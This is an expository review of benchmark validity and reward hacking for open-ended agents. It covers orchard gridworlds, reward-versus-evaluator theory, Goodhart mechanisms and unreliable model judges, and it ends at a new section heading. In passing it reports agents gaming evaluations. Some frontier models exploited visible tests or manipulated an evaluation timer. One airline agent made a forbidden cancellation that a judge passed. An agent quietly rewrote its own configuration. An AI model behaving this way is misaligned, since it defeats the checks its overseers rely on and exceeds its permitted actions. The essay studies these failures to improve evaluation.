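# Benchmark validity for open-ended agents when evaluators and rewards disagree

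## What the agent optimises, what the evaluator judges and what a benchmark claims

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks and a procedure that turns what an agent did into a number. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and sees the result. Many current agents are language models that call tools such as a web browser or a database. Developers usually shape an agent with a reward, a signal that rises when the agent does more of what they asked for. Readers of the benchmark result often care about more than the reward measures, such as whether the agent followed the rules while pursuing its goal. Benchmark validity concerns whether the published number supports the conclusions those readers draw from it. Validity is hard to establish even for a fixed agent on a fixed list of tasks, and harder when the agent keeps changing and nobody can predict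 what it will do.

### A foraging world

In an invented example, several agents pick apples in an orchard on a grid. A picked apple grows back only while other apples hang nearby, so a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare. Each agent's only reward is a point for every apple it collects. The evaluator, the person who runs the test, also counts apples but marks a run down for every patch stripped bare. One agent learns to clear each patch completely before its rivals arrive. It earns the most points, but the evaluator fails it for destroying the patches.

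Researchers have built worlds very like this one. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, let agents learn by trial and error, each rewarded only for its own apples, and tracked the group on four other measures: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. For roughly the first 900 episodes the agents blundered about and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at harvesting and the stock collapsed. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had moved at random, so the collapse cost them their own reward as well. (A lone agent in the same kind of world learned to harvest sustainably. The reward caused trouble only once agents had to share.)

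Recovery began around episode 1,500 because the agents had learned to hit one another with a beam that removes a player for 25 steps, which left fewer pickers and put less pressure on the trees. Sustainability rose, but the agents were less peaceful. An evaluator who counts only living trees would call that an improvement, though one who also cares about the fighting might disagree.

### Four quantities

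Discussions of such cases tend to confuse four things. The construct is the quality that the benchmark's makers want to measure, such as coding ability or rule-following. The evaluator's judgement is the verdict a human or model gives, based on their own standard of good behaviour. The verdict can be wrong even by that standard, since an evaluator skimming the orchard's logs may miss a dead patch. The reward is the signal that trains the agent or determines which agents survive. The benchmark score is the number that readers get.

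The construct is the easiest of these to skip. A dead patch may not be a fault if the orchard benchmark is supposed to measure harvesting skill, but it is the main fault if the benchmark is supposed to measure stewardship. *The Benchmark Trap*, a 2026 critique of AI evaluation, reports that in a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half had a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure or no definition, and a little under half reported no validation.

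Reward and score are often the same number. A researcher who trains an agent on points and then reports its points is using the reward to measure success, and *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is common in reinforcement learning research. The two also coincide when developers keep whichever variants of an agent score highest on a benchmark, because the benchmark score is then a reward. They stay separate when the score comes from tasks or checks that played no part in shaping the agent.

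*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds that separation into a set of small test worlds. Each world has a reward function $R$, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function $R^*$, which represents what the designers actually want. When $R = R^*$, the paper classes the problem as one of robustness, because the agent has the right objective but may still fail to achieve it. When the two differ, the problem is one of specification. Leike, Martic and colleagues acknowledge that scoring an agent on a function it cannot observe may seem unfair, but reply that real deployments will often put agents in that position. The tests are possible because the designers could write down $R^*$ for a grid of at most ten cells by ten. In most real settings, $R^*$ exists only implicitly, in what people would say if they saw the agent's behaviour.

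A reward can differ from the evaluator's standard without being defective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put an agent in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. They evaluated the agent by its fitness, which rose by one for every time step it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They searched 3,240 reward functions for the one that produced the fittest agent. The best one penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more than being only hungry (−0.01), although the fitness measure did not include thirst. A reward that copied the fitness measure did very badly. Too much reward for drinking also failed, because it left the agent hungry though not thirsty. The evaluator's standard should therefore be compared with the behaviour a reward produces rather than with the reward's wording.

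Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success required that capability. Suppose a bug in the orchard credits an apple each time an agent steps on and off a certain tile. The agent's score then rises without any foraging. Shao and colleagues note that an invalid scoring path like this can inflate a result without any strategic behaviour by the agent. The US standards agency NIST took the same position in late 2025, writing that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, and that the model's own intent is a separate matter.

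### Open-ended worlds and evolving agents

An environment is open-ended when nobody can list the useful behaviours in advance and new ones keep appearing. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal version, which applies to any system that turns out a sequence of artifacts (designs, game strategies, behaviours) in front of an observer. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts. The system is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at $t$, something harder to predict always lies ahead:

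$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if a longer history always helps:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system is both novel and learnable to an observer. A television showing random static fails because it offers nothing new once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. A television that switches to an arbitrary new channel at intervals also fails, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The definition depends on the observer, who chooses what the error measures and therefore which features count as interesting. It also allows for degrees. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, as open-ended for about a month of training, after which novelty levelled off.

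*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent variant of the orchard with many more possible rules. Its apples have five colours and three stages of ripeness, and for each colour the game randomly sets which stage gives the highest reward and, separately, which stage regrows fastest. There are $(3!)^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$ possible rule sets, and the players are not told which one applies. Teams of five copies of one language model had five attempts at each orchard and could carry notes over. Every team among the eight models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, eventually exhausted the apples. The sample is small, at three orchards per model, but the strongest model explicitly discussed the dilemma in its notes, so ignorance of it cannot be the whole explanation. Whether a fixed generator with sixty million settings is strictly open-ended is debatable, but it certainly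 has too many for anyone to write out the right behaviour for each.

The agents may change as well. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the process as a repeated update,

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

where $\Pi_j$ is the whole agent system (model, prompts and memory, tools, architecture), $\tau_j$ its trajectory, meaning the full record of a run, and $r_j$ the feedback on that run. Their formal objective is to maximise a utility $U$ summed over tasks, and $U$ may combine the feedback with other indicators such as robustness. The feedback that drives the change and the quantity the designers want to maximise therefore have separate symbols, and nothing in the equation forces them to agree.

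Evolution in this broad sense takes three routes. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters. WebRL, described in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), turns the web tasks an agent has failed into its next training material. In selection, developers or an automatic procedure produce variants and keep the ones that score well. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) counts such evolving populations as self-evolving systems, along with agents that train themselves and agents that curate their own memory. In self-editing, the agent rewrites its own prompts, memory, tools or code. Voyager, for example, builds a library of reusable skills, and Gödel Agent modifies its own implementation. Stored material counts as evolution only if it changes what the agent does later, so keeping a log is not enough.

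Both kinds of change make it even harder to write a complete reward. Leike and colleagues call listing safety constraints explicitly labour-intensive and brittle. Booth and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement learning experts to design a reward for a modified version of the food-and-water grid, and 53% wrote one whose optimal behaviour departed from the task. The typical mistake was to rate how good each situation looked on its own, although a learning algorithm adds up the ratings over time. On that grid, it is easy to write a reward that makes standing at the water and drinking the best plan.

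In an open-ended world, a designer who writes "one point per apple" also cannot add a penalty for a tactic that nobody has thought of yet. The position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) argues that a check an agent passes today covers the artifacts it produces today, and later ones can exceed the acceptable risk. An agent that edits itself can also change its own stored rules. The paper relays a report that an agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job to add new behavioural instructions to the agent's configuration file, and that people noticed the drift only two weeks later.

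### A grader can be consistent and wrong

A reward, a judge or a score should meet two criteria from measurement theory, reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the result as a measure of the construct it is meant to measure. A reliable measurement is not necessarily valid. Caban (2026) observes in *Measurement Without Validity* that a panel of raters can agree perfectly about a distorted input, in which case their agreement shows only that they all saw the same distortion. This is true of both percentage agreement and statistics that correct it for chance.

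*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives an example from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated airline and retail customers and can change their records. The benchmark scores the agent by comparing the final database with an answer key. A deployed service has no such key, so companies often use a model judge, a language model that reads the conversation and returns pass or fail. In one episode, a customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends pleasantly, and the judge returns a pass.

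Over 2,160 episodes, the judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Two people then labelled 120 episodes by hand and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed 10 or 11 of those, depending on the version, and supplying the policy document or the full transcript made no difference. A stronger model passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes, which looks more like a stricter threshold than better discrimination. A simple rule that used no model also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. However, the rule had the advantage of using the answer key to determine whether a change was called for.

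Eleven episodes is a small sample, but *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports a similar pattern across seven judges and four domains. It tests whether a judge's verdict stays the same when an edit doesn't affect the construct, and whether it changes when a small edit does. The judges scored 0.945 on the first test and 0.319 on the second. A judge that always answered "pass" would get a perfect score on the first, so a high agreement figure by itself is weak evidence.

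### Four explanations for a disagreement

In the orchard example, an agent ranks first on points, but the evaluator has failed it. The reward may be faulty, the evaluator may be mistaken, the two may measure different constructs, or one of them may be noisy. More than one of these can be true at once.

Noise is the easiest explanation to check. An experimenter can have the evaluator grade the same log again without seeing the first verdict, and run the same agent again in a fresh orchard. If the verdict or the ranking flips, part of the disagreement is noise, and averaging over more runs should shrink it. Any disagreement that remains after averaging needs another explanation. In Im's data, inconsistency in the judge's verdicts could account for a point or two of a gap of nearly 44 points.

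If the points and the evaluator's marks measure different constructs, they should disagree mostly in runs where those constructs diverge. Separate, independent counts of food and dead patches would test this. The points should track the food count, the evaluator's marks should track both counts, and the conflict should mostly vanish in runs where no patch dies. Im had the annotators label task success, policy compliance and the decision to change a record separately for a similar reason. The rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) likewise covers whether a test distinguishes its construct from neighbouring ones, and whether its makers ruled out other explanations such as memorisation.

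A mismatch between what a benchmark claims to measure and what its evaluator judges can be mistaken for noise, but it can do more harm. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that set out to count false assertions by agents working in teams. The study's judge in effect counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so it marked an agent that reported a teammate's mistake as having made one. Three capable judges reproduced the error when scored the same way. The mismatch was correlated with the treatment under study, so it biased the comparison, and more runs would not have averaged it out.

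An evaluator's verdict can be checked by fixing the standard in writing and having other people apply it to the full record of the run without knowing the verdict. The evaluator was wrong if the facts contradict its verdict under its own standard, as with the judge that passed forbidden cancellations. A hidden measure of good behaviour can mislead in the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran language models through the old gridworlds, including one that tests whether an agent resists being switched off. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure and −1.64 on the visible reward. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect and walked into it. Only the trajectory revealed that the score of 41.27 did not reflect principled restraint.

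The remaining check is to compare the rewards for two runs that the standard clearly separates, one that strips the orchard and one that spares it. If the stripping run earns more, and careful regrading upholds the evaluator's verdict, the reward gives the agent an incentive to do worse by the standard. Further training on the same reward should then widen the gap, whereas noise would leave it about the same.

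Experiments may be unable to show whether a reward is faulty or measures a different construct from the evaluator, because both explanations predict much the same data. The answer depends on the purpose the reward was meant to serve. If the designers wanted stewardship and wrote "one point per apple", the reward is faulty; if they wanted harvesting skill, the reward works as intended and the evaluator is judging something else. If nobody recorded the purpose, it can't be determined from the logs. When agents find a tactic that nobody foresaw, the evaluators may not yet have decided whether it counts as good behaviour, in which case there is no settled judgement for a regrade to recover.

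## Theory: when optimising a reward lowers the evaluator's score

The table shows five policies for the orchard, where the reward and the evaluator agree at first and then disagree. A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. For each policy, the table gives the average amount of food gathered per run, which is the reward, and the average number of patches stripped bare, which counts as damage. The evaluator's score is food minus three times damage.

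| Policy | Food (the reward) | Damage | Evaluator's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 4 | −2 |

From A to C, the agent only gets better at finding apples, so its reward and the evaluator's score both rise. D strips one patch and gathers two more apples than C, but the evaluator scores it one point lower. E earns the highest reward and the lowest score from the evaluator.

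Across policies A, B and C, the correlation between reward and the evaluator's score is 1.0. Adding D lowers it to 0.83, which many people would still call strong, although the policy with the highest reward no longer has the highest evaluator's score. With all five policies, the correlation is −0.35. Agreement on weak agents therefore does not guarantee agreement on strong ones. Better statistics could not have revealed the problem from A, B and C alone, because those policies never damage a patch and their results would be the same whether the evaluator's penalty were 0, 3 or 300. Benchmark makers face the same problem when they validate a score on today's agents and developers then train or select for higher scores.

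### When two rewards can never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for rewards that are safe to optimise whatever route the training takes. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total that policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

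$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders, though one may tie policies that the other does not. In the orchard, the food reward and the evaluator's score are hackable because they rank C and D in opposite orders. Unhackability is uninteresting when the two rewards rank every policy identically (equivalent rewards) or when one reward is constant (a trivial reward).

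Suppose the designer adds a penalty, so that the reward is food minus $w$ times damage. For any $w$ strictly between 2 and 4, the reward ranks the five policies in the same order as the evaluator. At $w = 2$, C ties with D and A ties with E, but no pair is reversed. The designer can therefore get the penalty wrong by a third and still have an unhackable reward, though training might settle on D because it ties with C.

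This tolerance disappears once the agent may randomise. Suppose it follows C in three-quarters of its runs and B in the rest. It then averages 5.5 apples and no damage, so its reward and evaluator score are both 5.5. At $w = 2$, D has a reward of 6 but an evaluator score of only 5, so it beats the mixture on reward and loses to it on the evaluator's score. The two rankings can be made to disagree in this way for every penalty other than 3, because some mixture of harmless policies always has a value between D's reward and its evaluator score.

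Skalse and colleagues prove the general version for any environment with finitely many states and actions. If the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that the action probabilities can be changed slightly in every direction, then two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition, so any reward that ranks those policies differently from the evaluator's standard is hackable unless it is constant.

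The proof rests on a fact about expected reward. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the visit count, the expected number of times policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

which is linear in the visit counts. Picture the policies as points on a map whose axes are those counts. Policies with equal reward lie along parallel straight lines. If the lines for two rewards run at an angle to each other, a small step from any interior point can climb on one reward and descend on the other. Such a step is impossible only when both sets of lines run the same way and rise in the same direction, and then the rewards are equivalent. (The full proof needs more care. Choosing "always left" or "always right" at the start of a hallway differs from tossing a coin at every step, so mixing two policies is not the same as averaging their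 action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues get round this by showing that a small solid region of policies maps onto a small solid region of visit counts.)

Restricting attention to good policies does not help, because the set of policies within any fixed distance of the highest reward still contains an open set. So does the set of policies that are nearly but not quite deterministic. With a finite list of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, some non-trivial reward is always unhackable but not equivalent, as with $w = 2$ above. The original proof of this second theorem used the condition on visit counts without stating it, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding it. A, B and C show why the condition is needed. They differ only in food, so any reward built from food and damage ranks them in the evaluator's order, in reverse,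 or all equal.

The guarantee for finite lists is only that a suitable reward exists, and the designer still has to find it. It also applies only to the current list. A population of evolving agents is finite at any moment, but a single new variant that gathered 5.5 apples without damage would make the $w = 2$ reward hackable.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with low reward and a high evaluator's score as evidence of hackability, even when training would almost never find that policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. If a pair is hackable, optimising the reward could lower the evaluator's score, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often this will happen.

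*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* addresses the parallel problem for environments, where the reward is right but the training simulator behaves slightly differently from the real world. If policies may change over time, any two non-trivial, non-equivalent simulators give opposite rankings for some pair of policies. Here, even limiting the choice to a finite list of policies gives no general guarantee against such reversals. However, the paper derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out reversals above a chosen size. The result matters for benchmarks because a test environment is a model of the place where people will use the agent.

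### Rewards that leave something out

The food reward omits damage. Whether an omission matters depends on how much the omitted things are worth together. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot then earns more reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

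*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses how much harm can result when a reward omits things people care about. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but the agent's reward depends on only $J < L$ of them. More of any attribute is always better, but a resource constraint limits what is achievable. Every attribute has a minimum value. The agent never stops changing the world to raise its reward.

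The paper's running example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16, and its reward covers only revenue and engagement. Shifting resources towards those two raises utility at first, to a peak of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The reward can keep rising after that, and if no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each rewarded attribute and zero on the others. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start, though an evaluator who checked at the peak would have reported an improvement.

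In that example the floor at zero limits the loss. The main theorem covers worlds where omitted attributes can fall much further. It requires that, for any chosen level of utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either unachievable or below that level. (Formally, the set of achievable states with utility at least $u$ is compact for every $u$.) Then, for every fixed reward that omits an attribute, continued optimisation pushes utility below any chosen level, provided the floor for an omitted attribute is low enough. The requirement holds, for instance, when each attribute brings diminishing benefit for the resources it consumes and some technical conditions are met.

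Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid this problem. The first is for the agent to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in reward is a real improvement. The second is for people to keep replacing the reward with one that covers the attributes they currently care about most, which works if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Both are hard to carry out. The first, for example, requires an agent to leave alone qualities that nobody has listed.

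A more recent model concerns limited evaluation directly. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give an agent a fixed budget of effort to divide among $N$ dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers only $K$. With $w_i$ for the designer's weight on dimension $i$ and $r_i$ for the reward's weight, the agent behaves as if it used the weights

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i,\\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

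The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the agent follows the reward rather than the designer's own priorities. Effort has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the designer would want, and generally puts in less. The reasoning comes from the economics of employment contracts, where workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

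An example shows how this result differs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. Suppose an orchard agent divides 100 units of effort between harvesting, which the evaluation covers, and tree care, which it does not. Both matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is 50–50, for a total quality of 14.1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a reward weight of 1 on harvesting, the agent splits its effort 80–20 and reaches 13.4. Doubling its budget raises the total to 19.0, so a more capable agent scores higher by the evaluator's standard but still falls short of the ideal. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.9 at the original budget lowers the total to 10.9. Wang and Huang thus prove that the agent falls short of the best possible allocation. Whether optimisation also lowers the evaluator's score depends on whether it makes the agent more capable or makes it give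 the reward more weight.

The paper extends the model to agents with many tools. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluation team that writes five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 and 500 of the 5,050. The covered share tends to zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. The paper concludes that hacking therefore grows without bound, but this requires distortion to increase with the uncovered share, which its main proposition does not establish. The paper also argues that one overall score covers just one dimension, however much the grader takes into account, but coverage depends on which qualities affect the score. The orchard evaluator's score is a single number, and an agent rewarded with it would choose C. The paper also suggests that sufficiently capable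 agents will begin to degrade the evaluation itself, but describes this as a conjecture.

### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy divides cases of Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise.

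Regressional Goodhart occurs because the measure correlates only imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. The tallest candidate will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies this case with the model $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ an error. If goal and error are independent, normally distributed and equally spread, a candidate who measures 4 points above average is expected to be 2 points above average on the goal, so selection still helps, but less than the measure suggests. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, and the correlation between $M$ and $G$ becomes negative among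 the top values of $M$. A benchmark with a few badly broken tasks could have errors of this kind, because an agent that finds those tasks gains far more than it would through ordinary skill.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the agent out of the range where the correlation held. *Embedded Agency* notes that this is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, which one can in principle correct by discounting high scores in advance. The orchard is an example of extremal Goodhart, because food stops indicating good foraging once agents can strip whole patches, and a discount estimated from A, B and C would not have predicted E.

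Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal share a cause, so that raising the measure does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, may learn to reward length. Selecting answers it scores highly then produces longer answers that are no better.

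Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left it out of its experiments, arguing that the models of the time were too weak, and warned that its measured curves might not hold for stronger ones. By 2026, models were capable of such manipulation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites cases from the evaluation organisation METR in which frontier models exploited visible tests, reused cached answers or manipulated the evaluation's timer. The survey argues against combining these behaviours into one rate of reward hacking. The four mechanisms support this argument, because a single rate would group an agent that neglects tree care with one that edits the apple counter, even though more complete scoring would help with the first and securing the counter would help with the second.

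### Measuring the fall from a reference policy

If almost every reward is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, the term cannot separate a sensible reward from a hopeless one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward training. The reward is treated as a proxy for the evaluator's standard, and it is a correlated proxy if its value has a positive correlation $r$ with the value under the standard over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy does worse than the base policy by the evaluator's standard. The proxy is hackable if the best policy for it does worse than the base policy by that standard.

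This correlation is calculated across individual steps of a single policy, not across the five policies above. With C as the base policy, no step causes damage, so the food reward and the evaluator agree perfectly ($r = 1$). The highest-reward policy, E, still gets a score of −2 from the evaluator, compared with 6 for C, so the reward is hackable.

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether optimising the reward counts as hacking can depend on the reference agent. If E is removed, D has the highest reward, and its evaluator's score is 5. Optimising the reward has then helped relative to B, which scores 4, but counts as hacking relative to C, which scores 6. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the pair is hackable with either reference, because C and D remain in the set. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition addresses the more practical question of whether keeping the existing agent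 would have been better.

Their main theorem bounds the possible loss. Let $\Delta_{\text{standard}}$ be the new policy's gain over the base policy under the standard, and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ its gain under the proxy. Each gain is divided by the spread of that quantity over the base policy's steps. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{standard}} \ge \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

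The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. If $r = 0.8$ and the new policy improves the proxy by one unit of spread, the standard must improve by at least half a unit when $\chi^2 = 1$. When $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound is −0.25, so the new policy might be worse than the base policy. The bound applies only if the base policy sometimes reaches every situation and action that the new policy reaches. In the orchard, C never strips a patch, so we can't conclude anything about D or E from the perfect correlation under C.

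Measuring drift by the situations an agent reaches, rather than by its single decisions, matters when the agent acts over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a controller for diabetes patients whose reward favours cheap treatment. The controller gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the small reductions add up and carry blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that limits on almost any measure of change in action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement in general. In their traffic simulator, rewarding average speed leads automated cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

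The definition fitted all five of their test environments. In each one, the reward was correlated with the standard under the base policy, but unrestrained optimisation lowered the score on that standard below the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds on the same definition. It proves, under its assumptions, that optimising a reward repaired with feedback leaves the agent no worse than the reference policy, which is a weaker guarantee than unhackability but much easier to achieve.

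### When a different reward serves the evaluator better

Despite these results, using a reward that differs from the evaluator's standard is not necessarily a mistake. Singh and colleagues got their fittest agent from a reward that penalised thirst, even though Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that this reward is hackable with respect to the fitness measure over all stochastic policies.

The search for such a reward has a formal statement, which Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, adapt from Singh's work:

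$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle L(R),\,E\rangle}\big[\,\mathcal F(h, E)\,\big].$$

Here $L(R)$ is a learner trained on reward $R$, $E$ is the environment, $h$ is the history of how the learner's policy changes, and $\mathcal F$ is the designer's fitness function. The designer picks the reward whose resulting history scores highest on $\mathcal F$. If the learner could immediately find the best policy for any reward, no reward would do better than fitness itself. Real learners have limited time, memory and foresight, so a reward can also guide them. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) treats the task as designing rewards for such bounded agents.

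With many agents, training on a reward other than the designer's objective can greatly improve the score on that objective, though a poor substitute can lower it. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, 168 learning agents each choose one of seven nights to go out, and the designer wants a high "world reward" for the whole group. When every agent received the world reward itself, the group averaged 6.01. Each agent's choice affects that total so little that the agent can hardly learn from it, a difficulty that *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes as poor learnability. Rewarding each agent based on the difference it made to the total raised the average to 13.05, while dividing each night's reward among those who attended lowered it to 3.25.

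A substitute reward that helps at first can also stop helping later. *Evolution of sustained foraging in 3D environments with physics* (2011) evolved simulated creatures to reach food. Under an early fitness function, the best creatures barely moved because the function gave too little credit for locomotion. Adding a term for distance travelled got them moving. As the creatures became faster, however, this term could outweigh the rest of the fitness function, since evolving a quicker gait was easier than evolving better steering.

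*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a bonus for a useful intermediate step can badly misdirect a strong optimiser. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching a goal, then must spend about 1,000 steps in an ordinary state before it can try again. Pursuing the goal then yields about 0.1 per step. If the designer adds a bonus of 5 for each step spent at a stepping stone to the goal, the agent gets the most reward by staying there forever. Singh's thirst penalty also rewards a means to an end, but the two cases differ in the size of the incentive and the strength of the learner. A weak learner may need the hint, but a strong one will find any loophole in it, so a developer who keeps the same reward while an agent improves should expect it to become less helpful and more harmful.

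### Assumptions that fail for real agents

Skalse and colleagues assume a finite, fixed environment and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action, but graders of language-model agents usually look at a finished piece of work or the whole run. The definition of a situation can include the run's history, but then almost every situation occurs only once, and visit counts become impossible to estimate. Training also reaches only a small part of the space of stochastic policies. The theorem is therefore too pessimistic for a given agent, because many of the reversals it allows would never occur. This is less reassuring in an open-ended environment, where new behaviours keep enlarging the part that training reaches.

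In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, losses are unlimited only if the reward never changes and optimisation never stops, but developers end training runs and revise rewards. Some qualities also improve together, as when clearer code is easier both to test and to maintain. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken their result, but argue that a shortfall remains as long as the link is imperfect. Their model also assumes that an agent behaves as if it were dividing its effort sensibly under stable weights. They say this assumption could be tested, but they have not tested it.

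The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues holds only if the reference policy has already visited everything the new policy visits. An agent with a new tool breaks this condition the first time it uses the tool, and an agent that rewrites its own code may break it often. Such an agent needs new comparisons with the evaluator's standard, because the old correlation no longer supports any guarantee. The optimal reward problem has a similar weakness. Abrantes and colleagues point out that when several agents learn at once, each changes the others' environment, so the best reward for any one of them keeps changing. They propose a fixed reward for survival and reproduction that stays aligned with evolutionary fitness in simulation, but do not claim it is the best one.

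In all these models, the evaluator's standard is also a fixed function that is right by definition. In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the standard and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train an agent directly on the larger model, because they had found that an agent could hack that one too with enough optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the reward change over time, but what people want stays the same in their model too.

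## Controlled experiments that measure both reward and good behaviour

The theorems on proxy rewards show that optimising the reward can lower the evaluator's score, but not how often or by how much this happens with real learning algorithms. Researchers can measure this by defining both the reward and the evaluator's standard in advance, letting agents pursue only the reward, and scoring them on both. They can then keep the tasks fixed, vary one factor, such as the agent's size or the wording of its instructions, and measure how the gap between the two scores changes.

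### Larger agents and faulty rewards

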